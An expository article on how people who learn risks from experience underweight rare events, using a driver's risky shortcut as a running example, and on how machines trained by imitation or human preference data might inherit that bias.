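# How learning from experience makes people underweight rare events, and what machines trained on those people inherit

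## Two ways of learning a risk, and three ways of learning from people

People learn about a risk either by being told the odds or by living with the risk and seeing what happens. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have found that the two routes lead to different choices. People tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more probable than it is when they have read its odds, and less probable than it is when they have learned about it through their own trials. This matters for artificial intelligence because engineers train many systems on what experienced people do, or on which behaviour people prefer, so the systems could inherit a habit of neglecting rare harms.

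Consider a driver with a shortcut that gains 1 unit on every trip (of time, fuel or money, whatever the driver is counting). On 1 trip in 1,000 the shortcut ends in a crash that costs 5,000 units. The average result per trip is

$$1 - \frac{1}{1000}\times 5000 = 1 - 5 = -4$$

so the shortcut loses 4 units per use, and a driver who wanted the best average would never take it. Day to day it looks quite different. A driver who has taken the shortcut 200 times has about an 82% chance of having seen nothing but gains.

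*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) drew the distinction in the terms researchers now use. In a decision from description, a person has read or heard the possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a decision from experience, the person has only seen outcomes one at a time, without being told the probabilities. The paper opens with the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors have the same figures but have also vaccinated many children and seen hardly any of these reactions, so doctors and parents can disagree about the vaccine while accepting the same numbers.

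Hertwig and colleagues counted an event as rare if its probability was 20% or less, a cutoff they admit is somewhat arbitrary. In safety work, the events of interest often have probabilities far below 1%. People underweight a rare event when they choose as if it were less probable than it is. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) stress in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that the term describes choices and leaves open what the chooser believes. A driver could know the exact crash rate on a shortcut and still choose it as if a crash were less likely.

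The standard account of decisions from description is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which researchers infer from choices, where a textbook calculation would use the probability itself. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the weight a formula:

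$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability. People's values are lower, so they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted the curve to each student's choices. The median exponent was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a loss with a probability of 10%, an exponent of 0.69 gives 0.204 / 1.200, or a weight of 0.17. Extending the curve to the shortcut's 1 in 1,000 would give a weight of about 0.0084, eight times the true probability, but that figure is unreliable because Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonable fit only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may either ignore very small probabilities or greatly overweight them.

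### The 2004 experiment

A few studies had already found choices that contradicted this curve. People in those studies learned the odds from feedback, but they also chose repeatedly, so either could have caused the result. Hertwig and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the two.

They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a set of choices between two options. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and were told only that each had some distribution of payoffs. Each click was free and drew one random outcome from that button's distribution, but paid nothing. Students could click in any order, as often as they liked, before choosing one button for a single draw with real payoffs, at 2 cents a point. Each student worked through three of the six problems, so every percentage below is based on 25 people.

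| Problem | Option with the higher average | Option with the lower average | Chose the higher average after description | Chose the higher average after experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win 4 (80%) | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | Win 4 (20%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Lose 4 (80%) | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | Win 32 (10%) | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
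| 6 | Win 32 (2.5%) | Win 3 (25%) | 64% | 12% |

In every gamble the remaining probability goes to an outcome of 0.

Problem 3 is the closest to the shortcut. Its gamble loses 3.2 on average, slightly worse than the sure loss of 3. Most students who read the odds took the sure loss. The weighting formula predicts this, because a weight of 0.17 on a loss of 32 comes to 5.4, well above 3. The prediction still holds under the theory's further assumption that people feel each extra unit of loss a little less. But 72% of the students who had clicked took the gamble.

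Underweighting does not always make people choose badly. In Problem 1 the rare event is winning nothing, and a person who neglects it is drawn to the gamble, which has the higher average payoff. So 88% of the students who learned from experience picked the better option, against 36% of those who read the description. Across the six problems the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction that underweighting predicts, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except Problem 2.

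The students drew a median of only 15 times per problem, divided roughly evenly between the buttons. In Problem 5 the median student drew seven times from the button that could pay 32, and 18 of the 25 students never saw a 32. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Small samples like these are one of several proposed causes of the underweighting.

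Each percentage comes from 25 people, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Hertwig and Wulff report a later meta-analysis in which experiments of this design that compared a risky option with a safe one found an average difference of 18.7 points, about half of what the 2004 experiment found. The rarest event in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 2.5%, and the shortcut's crash is 25 times rarer.

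### Three laboratory procedures

Psychologists call this difference between choices from description and choices from experience the description–experience gap. Hertwig and Erev's *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009) compares three versions of the two-button task that psychologists have used to look for it. The 2004 experiment used free sampling, in which people explore at no cost and then make one choice that counts.

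In choice with partial feedback, every click counts from the start. The person presses a button, sees the payoff they received and presses again, for 100 rounds in one large set of problems. Exploring competes with earning, because each click used to check a doubtful button could have gone to the one that seems better. Greg Barron and Ido Erev used this procedure for Problem 1 in 2003 and found 63% choosing the gamble. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same options to people in 1979, 20% chose it.

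Choice with full feedback adds one piece of information. After each click the person also sees what the other button would have paid.

The gap appears under all three procedures. Even after a hundred rounds of full feedback, rare events had less effect on choices than their probabilities warranted, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as the result of students sampling too little.

The driver's experience is closest to partial feedback. Every trip has real consequences, and a driver who takes the long way round never learns whether the shortcut would have ended in a crash. An employer who sends every crash report to every driver gives the drivers something closer to full feedback. If the employer also prints the crash rate, the drivers have a description to compare with their own experience.

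### Three ways to train a machine on people

Suppose engineers want a machine to drive as this driver does, or at least in ways that people approve of. The person whose behaviour they record as training data is called the demonstrator. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer "teacher" to the more usual "expert", because the people who supply the data need not be experts.

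Behavioural cloning is the most direct use of the recordings. Each recorded moment becomes an example that pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that the demonstrator took. Engineers then use ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy π, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a fixed menu of actions the loss to minimise, as written in *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that move among people, is

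$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

where *D* is the set of recordings. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the loss is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. If the driver took the shortcut on 95 of 100 mornings that look alike to the policy, the loss is lowest when the policy gives the shortcut a probability of 0.95. Savings and crashes appear nowhere in the formula, so whatever the driver knew or felt about the danger reaches the policy only through the driver's actions. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists among the method's assumptions that the expert acts optimally. The approach is in wide use all the same, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, count demonstrations among the main sources from which robots learn physical behaviour.

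Inverse reinforcement learning begins with the same recordings, but here engineers look for the rewards and costs that would explain them. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The inverse problem runs from behaviour back to reward, and it has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, for instance, and so is consistent with anything the driver does. Many current methods deal with this through the maximum-entropy principle, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces to work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 onwards. Their model makes the probability of a whole course of action ξ grow exponentially with its total reward:

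$$P(\xi\mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\,w\cdot\phi(\xi')}}$$

Here φ(ξ) counts features of the trip, such as minutes on the road or uses of the shortcut, and the weights *w* set what each feature is worth. Training maximises the sum of log *P*(ξ | *w*) over the recordings, which makes the recorded trips as probable as possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the gradient as the feature counts in the recordings minus the counts expected under the current weights, so training adjusts the weights until the two match.

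The inference depends on how the engineers model the driver's choices. In one common model, which appears in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, an expert knows the reward function and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/λ). *Q* is the long-run value of the action, and λ sets how noisy the expert is. When λ is near 0, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when λ is very large, the choice is close to random. This model allows for random errors in any direction, but underweighting a crash biases the driver towards the shortcut every time the choice comes up.

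Engineers can also do without a demonstrator and train a reward model on people's judgements. A rater looks at two answers from a language model, or two clips of a robot at work, and marks the better one. The reward model *r* gives each a score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the scores into a probability that a person prefers *a* to *b* in context *x*:

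$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*ʷ) − *r*(*x*, *a*ˡ)), where *a*ʷ is the item the rater preferred and *a*ˡ the one the rater rejected. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for this kind of data. If three raters in four prefer the first clip, the loss is lowest when its score is higher than the second's by ln 3, or about 1.1. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so comparisons can determine only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A single score therefore does not measure an amount of benefit or harm.

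*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built by adding a single-number output to an existing language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and training it on pairs of responses that people had compared. The paper treats the score as a proxy for response quality. Developers then usually train the AI system itself to produce behaviour that scores well.

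There are four steps between the crash and the machine. The driver experiences the shortcut, the driver chooses, engineers record the choice (or a rater's preference, which is also shaped by experience), and a learner fits a model to the record. If the finished model takes the shortcut, the problem may have entered at different steps. The driver may have underweighted the crash, so that the model copied a biased choice. Or the crashes may happen mostly in fog, when the driver sensibly avoids the shortcut, but nobody recorded a foggy morning. This is a coverage gap, meaning that situations that matter in use are missing from the demonstrations or very scarce in them. Or the driver may have chosen well and the recordings may include fog, but the learner fitted the many clear mornings at the expense of the few foggy ones. Recording more foggy mornings would close the coverage gap and might help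 the learner, but it would not correct the choices of a driver who takes the shortcut in fog too.

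## Why people with experience underweight rare events

A driver might take a shortcut that is worse on average because they have never crashed on it. Or they might know of several crashes but still judge the shortcut by their last few trips. Showing the driver more records would help in the first case but do little in the second, so it is useful to know how much each cause contributes.

### Never meeting the rare event

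If an event happens with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without meeting it is

$$P(\text{none in } n) = (1-p)^n$$

| Trials | Event with p = 0.1 | Event with p = 0.01 | Event with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 37% |
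| 3,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

If a rare event has probability *p* on each try, it takes an average of 1/*p* tries to see it once, but someone who tries that many times still has more than a one in three chance of never seeing it. A driver with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash on each trip would need about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of at least one crash, which would take more than eight years at one trip a day.

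Small samples lead some people to overestimate a rare event, but they lead more people to underestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues consider 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of producing a rare event. Of these, 285 see the event exactly twice, which matches its true rate, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. The imbalance is much larger for the shortcut, where the chance of a crash is 1 in 1,000 per trip. Of 1,000 drivers who each take it 100 times, about 905 never crash. The other 95 or so crash at least once, which is at least ten times the true rate. The average crash rate across all the drivers is accurate, but most of their individual records make the shortcut look safe.

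Sampling error could explain the description–experience gap even if people weigh the frequencies they have seen just as they weigh stated probabilities. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued this in 2006 after reanalysing the 2004 experiment. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, the usual curve, in which people overweight small probabilities, fit the choices reasonably well.

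Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tried to separate this explanation from three others. They had 198 people at the University of Nottingham value gambles, each represented by a deck of 40 cards in two colours, where the colour of the card drawn decided the prize. Everyone knew the two possible prizes, but each of the five groups learned the mix of colours in a different way.

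| Group | How people learned the mix | Compared with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Read the percentages | – | – |
| Full record | Turned over all 40 cards, knew this was the whole deck, and kept a record on screen | Description | Reading odds or seeing cards |
| No record | As in the full-record group, but with no record on screen | Full record | Memory |
| Unsure | As in the full-record group, but nobody told them that 40 cards was the whole deck | Full record | Dislike of unknown odds |
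| Short sample | Turned over only 18 cards, with a record | Unsure | Sampling error |

Each person chose repeatedly between a gamble and a sure sum, which the program moved up or down after every choice. To measure the gap, Cubitt and colleagues took the first choice for each of the six gambles with a rare prize or a rare blank, and counted how many of these choices fitted overweighting. The score was 9.35 points lower after experience than after description. That is close to the average of 9.7 that a meta-analysis found across 80 data sets. (The 18.7 points mentioned earlier covers only experiments that set a risky option against a safe one.)

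All the causes had effects in the expected direction, but the only one with a statistically significant effect by itself was drawing a short sample in which the rare card came up too seldom. This happened easily because a 40-card deck with a 2.5% event has only one such card, and a person who draws 18 of the 40 cards misses it 55% of the time.

Cubitt and colleagues also estimated the weight people gave to each probability, using a model close to prospect theory. People generally *over*weighted rare events, whether they had read the odds or turned over the whole deck. But people who had seen every card and had no record on screen still gave rare prizes less weight than people who had read the percentages. They may have forgotten some of what they saw, or they may have known they were forgetful and distrusted their own impression.

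With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of memory or ambiguity. It also included no losses. And the participants valued a gamble after looking it over, whereas the driver has to choose again on every trip and experiences the results of those choices.

### Going by a few trips when the record is long

People still underweight rare events when they have a long record of outcomes. The partial-feedback experiments that Barron and Erev published in 2003 ran for hundreds of rounds. *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) and *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (Blavatskyy, 2003) give the results. In the table below, any remaining probability is for an outcome of 0.

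| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B | Chance that B pays more in a round | Chance that A pays more | Choices of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 for sure | Win 4 (80%) | 3 | 3.2 | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Win 3 (25%) | Win 4 (20%) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Win 9 for sure | Win 10 (90%) | 9 | 9 | 90% | 10% | 56% |
| Lose 9 for sure | Lose 10 (90%) | −9 | −9 | 10% | 90% | 37% |
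| Win 3 for sure | Win 32 (10%) | 3 | 3.2 | 10% | 90% | 28% |
| Win 3 (25%) | Win 32 (2.5%) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2.5% | 24% | 30% |
| Lose 3 for sure | Lose 32 (10%) | −3 | −3.2 | 90% | 10% | 60% |

Most choices went to the option that was more likely to pay more in a given round, regardless of the averages. Blavatskyy pointed this out and showed that a rule of choosing that option also fits the second row, where neither option is more likely to pay more and people split almost evenly. Under this rule, the size of the difference doesn't matter, so a loss of 32 counts the same as a loss of 4. The rule predicts only which option is more popular. Several of the majorities are small, and Blavatskyy suspects that people spent some of their rounds finding out what the buttons did.

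In a later experiment, Barron and Yechiam ruled out the possibility that these people had simply been unlucky in what they saw. They asked 24 students to choose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lose 3 points on average. After every round, students saw the results of both options, and everyone got the same sequence, in which the loss of 20 came up exactly 15 times. The students chose the gamble 74% of the time overall and 80% in the second half.

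During the second half, Barron and Yechiam asked the students after each choice how likely the loss was on the next round. The average answer was 27%, though the loss had come up in about 16% of the rounds so far. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the loss while choosing as if it were less likely than it was, and none did the reverse. In a follow-up with 40 students, some of the gambles involved gains instead of losses, and people still chose the risky option about 80% of the time, which suggests that a taste for gambling with losses doesn't explain the choices. The stakes were tiny, however, since a loss of 20 points cost a student less than 4 cents.

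Telling people the odds doesn't necessarily keep them from underweighting rare events once they start getting feedback. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, the same odds and stakes as the shortcut's crash. Only 20% took the gamble. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* compares this with an experiment in which people read that they could lose 1 for sure or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and then chose 25 times. For the first five rounds they got no feedback, and they took the gamble 49% of the time. From the sixth round they saw the payoffs of both options, and after about five rounds with feedback they were taking the gamble 65% of the time.

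### A model of the small sample

Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people decide from a few of their past experiences, even when they have many to draw on. The simplest version of the idea is easy to write down. A person thinks back to *k* past rounds, picked at random from everything they have seen, and chooses the option with the better average in those rounds. If a rare loss has probability *p*, the chance that *j* of the recalled rounds contain it is

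$$P(j) = \binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

The share of people who take the gamble is the sum of *P*(*j*) over every *j* that leaves the gamble ahead. In Erev's example, the recalled average loss on the gamble is 20*j*/*k*, against a sure loss of 1. As long as *k* is less than 20, a single recalled loss is enough to put people off. So only those who recall no loss at all take the gamble, and their share is

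$$P(\text{gamble}) = (1-p)^k = 0.95^k$$

The predicted share is 95% with *k* = 1, 77% with *k* = 5, and 66% with *k* = 8, which is near the 65% observed in the experiment. But people who recall only two or three rounds and sometimes click at random would produce much the same share, because random clicking pulls every share towards 50%. The match therefore doesn't show that people recall eight rounds.

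The formula also implies that a majority will act as though the rare event didn't exist when (1−*p*)^*k* is above one half, or equivalently when *k* is below log(0.5)/log(1−*p*). Erev calculates that for a 1-in-20 event, this holds for any sample of 13 or fewer. For the shortcut's 1-in-1,000 crash, it holds for any sample of up to 692.

The same model predicts that people will favor the option that is better most of the time. Someone who recalls a single round picks whichever option won that round, so the share of people choosing the gamble equals the chance that the gamble beats the alternative, which is Blavatskyy's rule. When people recall many rounds, the recalled averages are close to the true ones, so they choose the option with the better true average.

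If the long way round counts as 0, the driver's recalled average for the shortcut is 1 − 5,000*j*/*k* per trip, where *j* is the number of crashes among the *k* trips recalled. One crash among fewer than 5,000 recalled trips makes this negative, so the driver takes the shortcut only if they recall no crash. For an expert who recalls 100 trips, the probability of that is 0.999^100 = 0.905. About nine experts in ten therefore take a shortcut that loses 4 units per trip on average, and they do so by following the sensible-looking rule of choosing what has worked best in the cases that come to mind.

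The 0.905 probability applies to two different kinds of expert. One has driven the shortcut 100 times and remembers every trip. The other is a fleet manager who has read the logs of 10,000 trips, including about ten crashes, but bases decisions on the roughly 100 trips that come to mind. Only the driver needs more data.

The fleet manager's case depends on recall being random, which is questionable for something as memorable as a crash. If crashes are easier to recall than ordinary trips, fewer than nine in ten would take the shortcut. Barron and Yechiam's students overestimated the probability of the loss, as expected if rare losses are memorable, but this had little effect on their choices. Nobody in these experiments faced an event as rare as the shortcut's crash, or one that could hurt them.

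### Recency, and the wave after a rare event

Which experiences go into the small sample? An obvious answer is the latest ones. If people mostly go by what just happened, a rare event will usually be absent, and they will underweight it. The standard way to model this updates the value *Q* of an option after each payoff *R*:

$$Q_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_t + \alpha R_t$$

Only the last payoff counts when α is close to 1, while the whole history counts when α is near 0. Researchers like the model because it requires a person to remember only one number per option.

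*On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (Erev, Cohen and Yakobi, 2022) tested this account against random recall. In the data, 246 people each chose 100 times between a safe button and two risky ones, in two or three versions of the task. The risky buttons usually paid a little more but had a 3% or 6% chance of losing 20. Other researchers had already fitted the updating model to each person and estimated α between 0.85 and 1 for 32% of them, which would make those people extremely short-sighted. Erev and colleagues replaced the updating equation with an average over randomly recalled rounds and left the rest of the model unchanged. They fitted both models to each person's choices in some versions of the task and used them to predict that person's choices in another. The random-recall model predicted better for 157 people, or 64%.

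People also chose a button more often after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds, by a median of 16 percentage points. Random recall predicted about the same difference, while the updating model predicted 41 points. People repeated their previous choice about 80% of the time, clearly more often than either model predicted.

In some versions of the original experiment, the experimenters raised a "tax" on the moderately risky button from 0.4 to 0.8 a round to make safe behaviour more attractive. In the two groups where the safe button paid a fixed amount, the accident rate rose instead, from 2.1% to 2.7% in one and from 2.6% to 3.8% in the other. With the higher tax, the most dangerous button paid best in 94% of rounds, and some people switched to that reckless shortcut.

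The latest outcome does have some effect. Barron and Yechiam's students chose the gamble 77% of the time after a round without the loss, and 56% of the time right after it. Yet they thought a loss was less likely right after one, putting the chance at 18%, compared with 28% after other rounds, as in the gambler's fallacy. Barron and Yechiam found the same combination outside the laboratory, where people behaved more cautiously just after a suicide bombing but believed that the risk had gone down.

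People's response to a rare outcome fades and then returns. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, found this pattern, which they call the wavy recency effect, in published data from repeated choices. Erev describes it for people who choose between a safe option and one with a rare, extreme outcome, and who see both payoffs. Their tendency to act on the rare outcome, for example by avoiding the gamble after a loss, is weakest three rounds after it occurs, then rises to a peak after 11 to 16 rounds. If people relied only on recent outcomes, their response would be strongest immediately and then steadily weaken.

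Plonsky and colleagues explain the wave as a search for patterns. They suggest that people look back for moments that resemble the present one, including in the outcomes that led up to it, and do whatever worked best then. Erev gives the example of a button that pays −1, −1, −1, +2, over and over, while another button always pays 0. After 15 rounds the first button has averaged −0.4, yet nearly anyone would press it in round 16, because a +2 followed every earlier run of three −1s. That choice relies on only three of the 15 experiences, and it is quite reasonable if the world has patterns.

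When outcomes have no pattern, the same habit makes people underweight rare events. Erev considers a gamble that wins 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10, and a person in round 64 who recalls earlier rounds that followed the same three outcomes as the last three. If none of those outcomes was a loss, about 44 earlier rounds look similar, and the chance that the gamble comes out ahead in them is 49.5%. If one was a loss, fewer than five earlier rounds look similar, and the chance rises to about 60%. So people have the fewest comparable memories shortly after a loss, when one would expect them to be careful, and are more likely to choose as if losses didn't happen. This reproduces the dip, though Plonsky and colleagues found that the real wave was even more pronounced than such rules predict.

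### The hot stove effect

*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that the wave after a rare loss depends on full feedback and does not appear under partial feedback. Under partial feedback, a person who has just lost stops pressing the button and so stops learning about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, because someone who has been burned keeps away from all stoves, including cold ones.

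This effect pushes towards caution, unlike everything above. Suppose a crash on the shortcut cost only 500, so that taking it gained half a unit per trip on average. A driver who crashes on the tenth trip has an average of −49 per trip. It would take 490 more trips without a crash to bring the average back to zero, and a driver who has given up the shortcut will never make them. A lucky driver overestimates the shortcut but keeps using it, so sooner or later a crash corrects the estimate. Denrell makes the general point in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who return to what they like and avoid what they don't will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He shows that the bias appears even if they only try the disliked option less often, rather than avoid it completely.

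*Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, cites a 2016 study of company executives by Dittmar and Duchin. Executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The effect weakens when other people choose for us. For example, a driver whose boss sends them back down the shortcut gets another chance to learn about it. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias against risky options, but makes people more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

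Which effect is stronger depends on how rare the event is and how many times the person has made the choice. Barron and Erev's experiments gave only partial feedback, so the hot stove effect was at work, but 60% of choices still went to the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. If drivers take the original shortcut until their first crash and then never again, 90.5% are still using it after 100 trips, 37% after 1,000, and only 5% after 3,000. An engineer recording their driving during the first few hundred trips would find most of them on the shortcut, and none of those drivers would have crashed on it.

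## Where the bias weakens or reverses, and whether experts show it

The driver takes the shortcut because learning from experience leads them to underweight the risk of a rare crash. The strength of this bias depends on the kind of choice, what the driver has seen, and how closely professionals' choices resemble those of students in laboratory studies.

### The size of the gap

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, gathered the raw data from 80 data sets that used free sampling and measured the gap in two ways. The first measure compares description and experience on the share of choices that underweighting of the rare event predicts. It gave the average gap of 9.7 percentage points mentioned earlier, and the gap went in the expected direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison.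 The second measure is the share of choices that prospect theory predicts with its usual overweighting of rare events. Experience lowered that share by 13.4 points on average, and did so in 29 of 35 data sets.

These averages hide a large difference between two types of choice.

| Type of choice | Average gap | Median number of draws | Share of the choices analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risky option against a safe one | 20.2 points | 14 | 28% |
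| Two risky options | about 7.5 points | 22 | 72% |

When both options are risky, both may contain a rare event, and the effects of neglecting each can cancel out. Many of these problems also could not have revealed a gap, because overweighting and underweighting predicted the same answer in 40% of the choices between two risky options, compared with 13% of the choices that included a safe option.

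So the long way matters as much as the shortcut. If it takes the same 40 minutes every day, the driver is choosing between a risky option and a safe one, and the gap is large in such choices. If it crosses a bridge that ices over a few times a year, the driver may neglect the risk of ice as well as the risk of a crash on the shortcut, and the two errors partly offset each other.

For choices with a safe option, Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap grew as the rare event became rarer. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap. It shrank as people worked through more problems in a session, but they were practicing laboratory problems in general, whereas a professional mostly practices one problem.

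### When people have seen the true odds

A good deal of evidence supports Fox and Hadar's objection that people may weigh what they saw quite normally but have seen an unrepresentative sample. In 36% of the freely sampled trials in the meta-analysis, people missed at least one possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

Sampling error does not explain the whole gap. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 trials in which the frequency a person saw was within a tenth of the true probability, such as 9% or 11% for a true 10%. A gap remained in these trials, and it appeared in five of the six problems that had enough of them to examine separately. They also list eleven comparisons from experiments that tried to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times. The gap in those ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with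 a weighted average of 14.8.

But a remaining gap doesn't prove that people underweight rare events. They could be overweighting them in both conditions, only less so after experience. Choices alone can't show which is true, because someone who prefers a sure 1 to a 10% chance of 10 may be underweighting the 10% or may value the tenth unit of money less than the first.

Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, separated how people value money from how they weight probabilities. They first measured how much each of 88 students valued different amounts of money, using a method that works however the student weights probabilities. They then calculated, for each student and gamble, a sure amount that the student would find exactly as good as the gamble if they used the true probabilities. Students who chose the gamble were giving the better prize too much weight, and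 those who chose the sure amount were giving it too little.

Aydogan and Gao had half their students read the contents of two urns of 20 balls. The others drew every ball from both urns, one at a time without replacement, so they saw the exact proportions. For a 5% chance of a prize, the evidence favoured overweighting by 28 to 1 among the students who had read the contents, but by only 1.25 to 1 among those who had drawn the balls. For a 10% chance, it favoured overweighting by 8.5 to 1 in the first group and underweighting by about 9 to 1 in the second. However, the second group's choices did not differ significantly from unbiased weighting at either probability, and the curve fitted to those choices still overweighted small probabilities, though less steeply than the first group's curve. Aydogan and Gao conclude that experience weakens the usual distortion without reversing it. With 43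 people in the second group and only gains at stake, mild underweighting at 10% remains possible.

Aydogan and Gao also point out that averaging over people can create a false impression of underweighting. Suppose everyone draws five times from an option with a 10% event, and half see it once while half never see it. The first half has experienced a frequency of 20% and the second 0%. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent for gains, the weight of 20% is 0.26 and the weight of 0% is 0, for an average of 0.13. The weight of 10% is 0.19. A researcher who treated the whole group as having experienced 10% would conclude that they gave the event less weight than people who had read the odds, although both groups used the same curve.

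These findings concern people who explore first and then choose once. Professionals usually choose repeatedly and experience each result, as in the feedback experiments of the previous section. In those experiments, people who had seen an accurate record still chose as if the loss were rarer than it was. Complete information does more to correct a single considered choice than to correct repeated choices.

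### The reversed gap

In 2016 Andreas Glöckner and colleagues published *The reversed description-experience gap*. As Wulff and colleagues tabulate its experiments, four of the five analyses gave a lower exponent for the weighting curve after experience than after description, for example 0.56 against 0.73, which means that people overweighted rare events more after experience. Aydogan and Gao note a possible reason: people who have only seen samples don't know the odds for certain, and people tend to distinguish less between small and moderate probabilities when the odds are uncertain.

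Published estimates of the probability-weighting curve disagree on its shape when people learn from experience. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found underweighting of rare events, 14 found overweighting, and the rest were in between or inconclusive. Glöckner's group found mild overweighting in one data set, while Markant and colleagues, who modelled people's searching together with their choices, found underweighting in the same data.

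The type of choice explains part of the disagreement. Glöckner's experiments and a study by Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig supplied 56% of the meta-analysis's choices between two risky options, a type of choice for which the gap is small. Wulff and colleagues fitted curves to the two types separately. For choices between a risky and a safe option after experience, the fitted weights were close to the true probabilities. For choices between two risky options, they showed the same overweighting as for described odds. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these fits.

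People may not be weighting probabilities at all. They could simply average what each button paid and choose the one with the higher average. In the meta-analysis, 89% of choices went to the option with the higher observed average when people had missed an outcome, and 66% when they had seen every outcome. Among people who read the odds, 55% of choices went to the option with the higher true average. Someone who has never seen the crash and takes the shortcut because its average looks better has calculated correctly from incomplete data. A set of demonstrations can be incomplete in the same way if it lacks foggy mornings.

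### Rare events that people remember too well

A crash is rare, but it is also the worst thing that has happened on the road, and people remember the best and worst outcomes disproportionately well. The first hint of this came from an experiment with no rare events. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) let students choose between a coloured door that always gave 20 points and another that gave 0 or 40 with equal chances, or between two doors that took away the same amounts. Students gambled more over losses than over gains when they read descriptions of the options, but more over gains when they learned the options by opening doors. The same difference appeared in a second experiment, which withheld feedback during the test so that fresh wins and losses could not excite the students.

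Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people may value experienced outcomes on a different scale. Ludvig's later work with Christopher Madan instead suggests that people recall the 40-point win and the 40-point loss too readily, so they chase the win and avoid the loss. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu argued in 2018 that such recall is a rational use of limited mental resources, because a person who can consider only a few possibilities benefits from including the ones that matter most.

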